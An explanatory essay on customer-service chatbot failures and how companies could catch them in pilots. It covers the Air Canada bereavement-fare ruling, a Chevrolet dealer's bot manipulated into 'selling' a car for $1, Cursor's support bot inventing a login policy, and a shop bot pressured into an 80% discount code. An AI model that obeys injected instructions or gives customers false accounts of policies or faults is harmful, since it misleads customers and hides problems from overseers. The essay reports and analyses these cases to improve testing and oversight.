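*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, recounts what the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt on November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. Moffatt had asked about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower fare if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

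| Date | Days since the chat | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 11, 2022 | 0 | Moffatt reads the chatbot's answer and books a flight to Toronto for the next day |
| November 16 | 5 | Moffatt books the flight home for November 18 |
| November 17 | 6 | Moffatt applies for the refund |
| February 5, 2023 | 86 | Moffatt emails the airline a screenshot of the chat |
| February 8 | 89 | The airline admits that the chatbot used "misleading words" |
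| February 14, 2024 | 460 | The tribunal orders the airline to pay |

A human employee might have caught the mistake on the first day. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars), but there is no evidence that they discussed applying for it after the trip.

Of the 89 days, 83 passed after Moffatt had applied for the refund. It is unclear from the decision whether the earlier emails mentioned the chatbot. Once the screenshot arrived, a representative took three days to recognize the fault and said the airline had noted it so that it could update the chatbot. The airline may have taken longer than 89 days to detect the fault, since earlier customers could have received the same answer.

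Moffatt claimed, in effect, negligent misrepresentation. That required proof of five things:

1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Relying on it caused a loss.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Moffatt had proved all five. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it didn't explain why. Rivers summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, wording that is often misattributed to the airline. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

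The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust the policy page more than the chatbot and shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the standard terms for passengers, but never submitted the text. It disputed Moffatt's figures without offering its own, so Rivers accepted $380 as the fare. It also wanted credit for a $200 coupon, which Moffatt denied accepting.

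Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. (The damages should apparently have been $670.88. The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favor.)

### Two common misreadings

Air Canada's chatbot may have given a pre-written reply that someone worded badly or forgot to update, though many accounts treat the case as an early example of a language model inventing a policy. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) lists it among the consequences of AI hallucinations. But the tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still chose from answers that employees had written in advance. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024),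 a lawyer's commentary, describes the decision as a small step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

The airline could have found this fault before the chatbot went live. An employee who clicked the link in the chatbot's own answer would have seen the contradiction in a minute. Testers could have asked about each of the airline's fare policies as a customer who hadn't left yet, one halfway through a trip and one already home, then compared the answers with the policy pages. If the answers were fixed texts, one person could have read them all. Testing a language model would have required asking each question several times and in different words.

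Such a test could have missed the fault if the chatbot and the page agreed at launch and the airline later changed one of them. In that case, only a test repeated after every policy change would have found it. The decision doesn't record when the airline wrote either text.

### A car for a dollar

Two later cases definitely involved language models. In 2023 Fullpath, which makes software for car dealers, began selling chatbots built on ChatGPT. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that several hundred dealers were using them after about six months. One of those dealers was Chevrolet of Watsonville, in California.

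On Saturday, December 16, a software engineer named Chris White was looking at cars on the dealer's site when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. He asked the chatbot to write a computer program, and it did. He posted the exchange online, and others soon joined in. According to the AI Incident Database, a user named Chris Bakke told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. It then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe SUV for $1. Gizmodo Australia reproduces his December 17 post announcing that he had just bought the car.

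Fullpath found out that Sunday, about a day after White's first question. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, received an automatic alert that one client's site had unusually heavy traffic, and moments later an employee shared a post about the prank. Fullpath quickly shut down the chatbot on that dealer's site. Journalists who tried Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the first reports found that the bots would discuss only cars, according to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT*.

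That was fast, but the alert tracked only the number of visitors, not what the chatbot told them. If White had not shared his discovery, his question would have been one among those from tens of thousands of shoppers who, by Fullpath's count, used its chatbots every day.

The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot* quotes Fullpath as saying that the chatbot had "thwarted every attempt" to hack it that weekend and had never shared the dealership's data. The claim about data may be true, but an attempt to make the chatbot sell a car for a dollar had plainly succeeded. Fullpath also said that the attempts were "not normal shopper behavior". The journalists who emptied the vending machine weren't behaving like normal shoppers either, but that doesn't excuse missing such failures in testing, because an off-topic request and an instruction to agree to everything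 are among the first things a hostile tester would try.

No dealer seems to have handed over a car, so the consequences were some embarrassment and the loss of one dealer's chatbot for a while. None of these accounts mentions a limited release with criteria for expanding it. Fullpath's customer base grew over six months, which shows only that it kept finding buyers.

### A login rule that didn't exist

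In April 2025, some customers of Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, found that Cursor logged them out when they switched computers. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they emailed customer support and got a reply signed "Sam", which said this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI system, and there was no such policy.

A customer posted the reply on Reddit, where others said they were canceling their subscriptions. Some used several computers for work and thought they would have to pay for each one. The company responded after about three hours, according to Fisher. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report by The Register, says that cofounder Michael Truell apologized and that the company refunded the customer who had raised the issue and began labeling AI-written support emails.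 The logouts turned out to be a bug that affected people with slow connections.

Nobody outside the company knows how many subscriptions it lost. The three hours are also counted only from the Reddit post. More than one customer had received the false explanation, and none of the reports gives the date it was first sent.

Sam's answer also concealed the bug. A customer who is told that a fault is a security feature has no reason to report it again, so engineers who judged the logouts by the number of complaints would have underestimated them.

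This fault is harder to test for than the one at Air Canada. Nobody could have written a question about these logouts before the bug existed, and the company may have had no page stating that customers could use several computers. But a tester could have described a few invented bugs to the agent and checked whether it replied that it didn't know the cause. Truell said the company used AI-assisted replies as the first filter for support email. Neither he nor the press reports mention a trial on a small share of messages.

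### Misinforming a customer and making a contract

Air Canada had to honor its chatbot's promise because a tribunal found that the airline had carelessly misinformed a customer. The tribunal did not find that the two had made a contract, nor did it decide that whatever a chatbot offers is binding.

To enforce a **contract**, a customer generally has to show that the company made an offer, the customer accepted it, and a reasonable person would have thought both sides meant to be bound. The customer can then claim what the company promised. For **negligent misrepresentation**, the company has to compensate the customer for the harm its careless statement caused, even if it promised nothing.

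A broken contract term and a misrepresentation can lead to different payments. Suppose a furniture shop's agent tells a customer that she can return a $900 custom-made sofa within 60 days, though the shop never takes custom orders back. If the promise was a term of the contract, she can return the sofa and get her $900. If it was a misrepresentation, the amount depends on what she would have done if she had known the truth. If she would have bought the sofa anyway, she has lost little or nothing.

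In Moffatt's case, the difference hardly mattered. Moffatt said they wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price, and Rivers set the damages at the gap between what they had paid and the bereavement fares. That is about what the chatbot had promised, which may be why so many people think the airline had to honor the promise.

Bakke would probably have failed on either ground. He had told the chatbot what to say, so he could hardly have believed that the dealer meant to sell him a car for a dollar, and he doesn't seem to have lost anything by relying on the offer. Business Insider states that the deal wasn't legally binding, and there is no sign that anyone asked a court to rule on it.

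Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a case at a small British shop, based on a Reddit post from February 2026. A customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, much as Anthropic's employees had done with their AI shopkeeper. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the order comments. The owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit.

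Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the doctrine of **apparent authority**. This doctrine binds a company to what its representative agrees to if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to think the representative had the power to agree. A chatbot presented as customer service under the company's logo could easily give that impression. Hinojosa also thinks a general disclaimer shouldn't free the company from liability, because the company chose the tool and the customer can't tell which promises are authorized.

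That argument is persuasive for an ordinary refund, but weaker for a discount that takes an hour of pressure to obtain. The shop's software also rejected the code the chatbot had invented, which limited the damage and was a sign to this customer that something was wrong.

### Rulings since 2024

Courts elsewhere have since reached different results, partly because the facts were different. In a case before the Hangzhou Internet Court in China, a user had asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave false information about one of the campuses, maintained that it was correct when the user objected, and then promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. After the user showed it the university's own admissions information, the chatbot acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999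 yuan and lost.

浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, gives the court's four reasons why the promise didn't bind the company:

- An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't act as a company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company hadn't used the model to express its own intentions.
- Ordinary social expectations and business habits didn't yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
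- Nothing indicated that the company had agreed to be bound by what the model wrote.

The user also claimed compensation for the false information itself. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. The company had displayed clear warnings that answers might be wrong and had used common methods of improving accuracy, such as having the model look up documents. The user couldn't prove a loss, or that the error had affected any decision about where to apply. Neither side appealed the ruling. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026, while CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* puts it in December 2025.

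The Chinese ruling conflicts less with the Canadian decision than it seems to, because the facts differ. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares, which is what such a chatbot is for, whereas the Chinese user was arguing with a general-purpose chatbot when it made an absurd promise. The Chinese court's second reason would also be hard to apply to a retailer that installs an agent specifically to explain its refund policy. The court's first reason is broader, however, and a company could try to use it in a case like Moffatt's.

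A German court took a stricter view in May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued the cosmetic-treatment company Aesthetify over the chatbot on its website. According to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026), the chatbot booked appointments, answered questions, and described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in aesthetic surgery and medicine. Neither doctor holds those specialist titles.

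The Higher Regional Court of Hamm banned the false claims. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, regardless of the data it had learned from. The case was about misleading advertising, so the association didn't need to find a patient who had relied on the answer. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final, with an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed.

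Outsiders again found the fault. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* describes how Aesthetify switched the chatbot off after a warning letter, adjusted it and turned it back on. The chatbot then answered questions about the doctors' qualifications neutrally. Asking it about Aesthetify's doctors would have been an obvious test before release.

DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision by mid-June 2026. A 2025 California law, AB 316, already blocks one version of Air Canada's defense. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or whether the harm was foreseeable.

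According to DLA Piper, the Canadian and German cases may mean that companies are in effect strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers, however careful the companies were. The Canadian decision doesn't quite go that far. Rivers applied a test of reasonable care and explained only briefly why Air Canada had failed it, mostly by rejecting the airline's point about the policy page. He mentioned no evidence of how the airline had tested its chatbot. A company with records of its tests, a staged release and prompt corrections might have a better defense under that standard. The Hangzhou court did examine the company's precautions, and they helped it win.

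### Why false promises surface late

Cursor's customers objected to Sam's answer within hours because it took something away from them. Moffatt had no reason to object to the chatbot's answer, which offered money, so a survey at the end of that chat would have recorded a success.

Air Canada's chatbot gave people 90 days to claim. Suppose the furniture shop's agent makes a similar mistake, wrongly telling one customer a day that they can claim a discount within 90 days, and each customer claims at a random time in that period. By the end of a 30-day canary, the agent will have made 30 false promises, but only about five customers will have tried to claim. If the shop took 83 days to connect a claim with the agent's mistake, as Air Canada did, it would not know about any of the false promises when it decided whether to widen the release.

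Even the five claims might not look like failures. A refund clerk who rejects a request because the customer applied after the trip has applied the policy correctly. The company's records then contain a satisfactory chat and a correct refusal, and only someone who compares the two can see the error.

Some customers will give up after the first refusal. Moffatt kept a screenshot, wrote to the airline for months and then brought a claim that took until February 2024 to resolve, all for $650.88. So the number of disputes that reach a manager is a poor measure of how many false promises an agent has made.

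A company can discover a chatbot's false promise sooner if an employee has to act on it. In June 2026 the OECD added such a case to its list of AI incidents, under the title *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026). The dealership's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer $27,162.79 Canadian for his car, which was the amount he still owed on his car loan, and booked an appointment to complete the purchase. An employee spotted the problem and called to withdraw the offer, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026).

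The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (2026) reports that, according to the sales manager, an employee's miscommunication led the chatbot to confuse the two amounts. The dealer restored the offer after a CBC News journalist got in touch, which cost it about $7,000 Canadian. No court forced it to pay, despite the headline. The appointment exposed the mistake before the sale, but the customer had already been counting on the money.

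### What a pilot would have to track

A company can look for false promises during a pilot without waiting for customers to discover them. It can list every commitment the agent makes, with the amount, conditions and deadline, and compare each with the policy in force that day. A second AI model could pick these commitments out of the transcripts. If the shop's canary deployment handles 500 conversations a day and one in 20 contains a commitment, one employee could check the resulting 25 conversations in a morning.

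The employee should look for commitments that no policy supports, as well as those that a policy contradicts. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a page on the airline's website. If nothing in Anysphere's documents covered how many computers a customer could use, a search for contradictions would have missed Sam's login rule, but asking for the rule's source would have exposed it.

The company also needs to connect each chat with what the customer does later. It could give every conversation a reference number that appears on any resulting claim, so that the clerk handling the claim can see what the agent said. It should separately count refused claims in which the customer cites the agent, because the total number of refusals also includes requests that never had any basis.

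Testers can find broken promises sooner by trying to claim what the chatbot offers. If staff posing as customers had used the British shop's coupon code on a test order, the checkout would have rejected it within minutes. At Air Canada, testers could have asked the chatbot about a trip already taken, filled in the refund form and seen what the refunds department did with it. This would also have tested the handover between the chatbot and the department, which testing the chatbot alone does not cover.

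Some promises will still get past these checks, so the company shouldn't count a promise as kept until the customer has received what the agent offered or the deadline has passed. With a 90-day window, the last promises from a 30-day canary stay open until day 120. A company that doesn't want to wait that long could at first limit the agent to commitments that come due quickly, such as delivery dates, and leave longer ones to people.

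The furniture shop could also decide beforehand to honor any reasonable promise the agent makes during the pilot and record what each one costs. If all 30 misinformed customers each claimed the amount Moffatt won in damages, the total would be about $19,500. Fewer customers would give up after a first refusal, and the shop would get a much better count of the agent's mistakes before making it available to every customer.

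## Commonwealth Bank's voice bot and the evidence on rollbacks

A company can also misjudge how much work its agent saves, even if the agent makes no false promises. In the summer of 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, decided that a new voice bot had made 45 customer service jobs unnecessary. The bank reversed that decision about a month later.

The bot went live in June on the bank's customer enquiry line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot found out what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist if necessary. A bank spokesperson said automating simple queries let staff concentrate on harder ones. In July, the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* reported that the bank was cutting 90 jobs, 45 of them because of the bot.

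The bank and the union disagreed about whether the bot had reduced calls. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports the bank's claim that it had cut them by 2,000 a week. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union says that its members saw calls rising and that the bank offered overtime and told team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank wouldn't disclose its call volumes.

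On August 21, the bank reversed the cuts, though it apparently kept the bot. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologized to the 45 workers, who could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for months.

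### How both sides could have been right

According to *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026), the contact center handles about 50,000 calls a day. If it handled a similar number in 2025, 2,000 calls a week was less than 1% of the total.

Suppose the bank had been getting 350,000 calls a week, and the number would have risen to 360,000 without the bot. If the bot dealt with 2,000 of them, staff had to answer 358,000. The bank could then correctly say that the bot had saved 2,000 calls, and the union could correctly say that staff were getting 8,000 more than before. The weekly total doesn't show how much the bot helped, because nobody knows what the total would have been without it. If calls had fallen by 2,000 for some other reason, the bank might have credited a useless bot.

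The bank also needed enough staff to answer the calls that still reached them, however much of any reduction was due to the bot. Even a real reduction of 2,000 calls would hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. At ten minutes each, those calls would take about 333 hours, or a week's work for nine people. The bank may have been counting on other savings, such as shorter calls once the bot had sorted them.

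The bank could have measured the bot's effect by sending a random half of callers to the bot and the rest to the old system. A general rise in calls would have affected both groups equally. The bank could have compared how many people in each group ended up speaking to an employee, and how many phoned again within a few days. If 60% of callers normally reach an employee, the claimed saving would lower that share by about 0.6 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small takes about 115,000 calls in each group, with the usual statistical error rates, and the bank gets enough calls for that in about five days. A longer trial would still have been wise, because callers may ask for a human more often until they get used to a bot.

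Commonwealth Bank employees noticed the problem from their own workload. Kathryn Sullivan, who lost her job after 25 years at the bank, had helped test its chatbot's answers, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. She chose not to return. A company that dismisses experienced staff soon after releasing new software loses some of the people most likely to notice that the software isn't working, and getting them back is harder than restoring an earlier version.

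The bank has since moved to a new customer service platform that it built with Microsoft. By the bank's count, 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 ended with the problem resolved in that channel. One of its managers called the improvement a "step-change", but Tarre's article gives no earlier figure for comparison. It also doesn't explain how the bank counts a customer who gives up on messaging and phones the next day.

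### Using the order of a rollout as an experiment

A company that releases an AI system to one group of workers at a time can use those still waiting as a comparison group. Suppose a call center gives an assistant to team A in March and to team B in June. In February, team A solves 2.0 problems an hour and team B solves 2.1. In April, team A solves 2.5 and team B solves 2.3. Team A has improved by 0.5, but team B has improved by 0.2 without the assistant, so the assistant probably accounts for only 0.3 of team A's 0.5 improvement.

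This assumes that both teams would otherwise have improved equally. If managers give the assistant first to the team that is learning fastest, the estimate will be too high. They can avoid this by choosing the order at random.

The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the staggered rollout of an AI assistant in customer support. The 2023 version of their study covered 5,179 support workers, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). Workers with access to the assistant were more productive and less likely to quit. Newer and less skilled workers benefited most, while the most skilled gained little. In the 2025 version, according to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour but on average hardly changed customer satisfaction or the share of problems solved.

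The assistant was an early system based on one of OpenAI's GPT models, and it helped people talking to customers. Current models are much more capable, and companies often let them deal with customers alone, so the size of those gains is a poor guide to what a new agent would achieve. However, the method works just as well for newer systems.

Ni and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, report a randomized trial that shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. The trial tested an Alibaba assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which support workers could send, edit or ignore. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 randomly chosen workers had access to it and 3,045 did not. All had been in the job for less than a year.

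| Measure | Change from the previous four weeks, workers with access | Effect of access, using the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | down 6.2% | down 7.9% |
| Length of the chat | down 5.0% | down 1.1% |
| Ratings of one or two out of five | down 3 percentage points | down 1.2 percentage points |
| Average rating out of five | up 0.11 | up 0.04 |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | no change | no significant effect |

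Without a control group, Alibaba would have credited the assistant with shortening chats by 5%, more than four times the estimated effect. The two figures are averaged across workers somewhat differently, which may explain part of the gap. But most of the workers had started only four or five months before the trial, so they were probably getting faster anyway.

Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem (last row), so ratings alone would have made Alibaba's assistant look more useful than it was. The average also hid harm to the fifth of workers who had the best ratings before the trial. The assistant lowered their ratings and increased repeat contacts. These workers spent longer away from each chat while handling others, and Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted their routine.

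Alibaba gave the assistant to all its support workers the day after the trial ended, almost certainly before it had fully analyzed the results. The trial was therefore more useful for measuring the assistant than for deciding whether to release it.

### How often companies withdraw agents

The Commonwealth Bank reversed a staffing decision, but many companies report a rollback, meaning that they withdrew the agent itself. The most widely quoted figure comes from Sinch, a Swedish company that sells communications services to businesses. In early 2026 it surveyed 2,527 managers and executives responsible for AI in customer communications at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% had rolled back or shut down an agent.

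Of the organizations that already had an agent in use, 74% had withdrawn one. Only 62% of those surveyed had an agent in use, so the figure rests on about 1,570 answers, and fewer than half of all the organizations surveyed had withdrawn an agent. The survey also left out organizations with no plans to use AI in customer communications, according to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026).

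Sinch asked whether the organization had ever withdrawn a live agent because of a "governance failure", and received these answers:

| Answer | Share of all answers | Share of reported rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, personal or other data leaked | 30.7% | 41% |
| Yes, invented content or risk to the brand | 20.8% | 28% |
| Yes, lack of auditability | 16.8% | 23% |
| Yes, another governance reason | 5.9% | 8% |
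| No | 22.8% | |
| Don't know | 3.0% | |

Sinch says the third reason affected 16% of rollbacks, but the shares in its table add up to 100% only if they include the companies that answered "no" or "don't know". Among companies that had a rollback, the share is nearly a quarter.

The word "ever" makes the question broad. A bank that paused one of its ten agents for an afternoon would answer "yes", as would one that gave up on agents altogether. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o after it had reached everyone would count the same as a canary release stopped at 1% of traffic. The 74% could therefore include many rollouts in which the staging worked as intended. To find out, Sinch would have to ask how many customers had the agent when the company withdrew it, and who noticed the fault.

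### Why careful companies report more rollbacks

Of the organizations that described their guardrails (the controls on what an agent may do) as fully mature, 81% had rolled back an agent. In Sinch's *74% of enterprises have rolled back live AI customer communications agents* (2026), Daniel Morris, the company's chief product officer, attributes this to better monitoring. He says the most advanced organizations see failures sooner but don't fail less.

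This is plausible, and another result from the same survey fits it. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that technical leaders reported rollbacks more often than business leaders, 77% against 69%. If some business leaders didn't know about a rollback, awareness alone can change the reported rate by about as much as mature guardrails seem to.

But organizations with mature guardrails may use more agents. If each agent has a 30% chance of being withdrawn at some point, independently of the others, a company with four agents has a 76% chance of at least one rollback and a company with five has an 83% chance. One extra agent could explain the whole difference. Sinch's own data support this reading, because the organizations with the most mature governance have also got furthest with deployment, according to its brochure for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

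The rollback may also have come before the mature guardrails. A company whose agent leaked customer data has good reason to improve its guardrails, and would then describe them as mature in a later survey. Sinch asked about past rollbacks and current guardrails, so its results don't show which came first.

The evidence for wider deployment is somewhat more direct than the evidence for better monitoring, since Sinch didn't measure how many faults each company missed. Sinch also applies the monitoring explanation inconsistently. In the brochure, it takes Europe's lower rate of rollbacks over leaked data (26%, against 31% worldwide) as a sign that privacy rules prevent incidents. By its own argument about guardrails, the lower rate might just mean that European companies miss more leaks.

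Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in how readers interpret the survey. An outside firm recruited the respondents, which makes the 74% more credible, but Sinch concludes that the underlying problem is poor communications infrastructure. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between organizations' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence in deploying AI. Yet Sinch found that 75% of confident organizations had rolled back an agent, almost the same as the overall rate, so confidence is a poor measure of success.

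### Why failures caught in pilots rarely become public

When a support worker catches an agent's false promise during a staff pilot, the company fixes the agent and usually tells nobody. The same promise puts the company in the news if a customer takes it to a tribunal, so public records contain far more failures that staged rollouts missed than failures they caught.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between an incident and a public database. Someone has to recognize that AI caused the harm, someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition; the biases at each step multiply.

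Suppose companies catch 100 faults in pilots for every ten that reach the public. An invented set of chances shows what the filters could do:

| | Caught in a pilot | Reached the public |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 100 | 10 |
| Someone recognizes the cause | 90% | 80% |
| Someone reports it publicly | 2% | 60% |
| The database picks up the report | 50% | 70% |
| It fits the definition | 90% | 90% |
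| Expected entries in the database | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Pilots caught 10 of every 11 faults in this example, but those faults make up only about one in five database entries. Someone who relied on the database would conclude that pilots usually miss faults.

Combining databases doesn't remove this bias. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines 9,705 news articles from three collections of AI incidents, but all three draw on news coverage. Public posts by users have a similar gap. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for AI misbehavior in posts on X, notes that developers inside companies may be unable to share transcripts because of confidentiality.

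Recorded incidents can also rise without agents getting worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI increases reporting, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Companies that spend more on detection find more violations, and Sinch's 81% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Some organizations, such as Salesforce, Anthropic and the UK's Government Digital Service, have published what they found in pilots. Their accounts help correct the imbalance, but each organization chose what to include.

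### What databases and compulsory reports add

An incident database is still useful to a company writing tests. It doesn't count the conversations that went well, so it can't show how often an agent fails, but a single entry shows that a failure can happen. The furniture shop could collect every recorded case of a chatbot inventing a discount or refund rule, then try the same requests on its own agent before release.

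Databases rarely explain why a failure happened or how long it lasted, but compulsory reports can. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. Under the third draft of the accompanying code of practice, providers would be asked to reconstruct the chain of events and analyze the root cause, including the outputs that contributed to it.

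Under such duties, for example, Meta sent breach notices to Maine and Nebraska that disclosed how long the misuse of its account-recovery tool lasted and how many people it affected. The public might never have learned this otherwise. But the notices don't describe any tests Meta ran before the release.

Disclosures to investors are less informative. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. It counts an incident as covered if a filing mentions that type of risk, even if the filing doesn't describe the incident. If the filing doesn't mention the risk, outsiders can't tell whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company didn't disclose the cost.

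Companies have little reason to report bad news when reporting is voluntary. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) therefore argues that regulation should back incident reporting in India's telecommunications industry. But a duty to report serious incidents would still leave out most faults that a pilot catches, because catching them early keeps them from becoming serious.

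To know whether pilots work, a regulator would need reports on uneventful ones too, including the number of cases at each stage, the faults found and who found them. Utah already requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with its agent.
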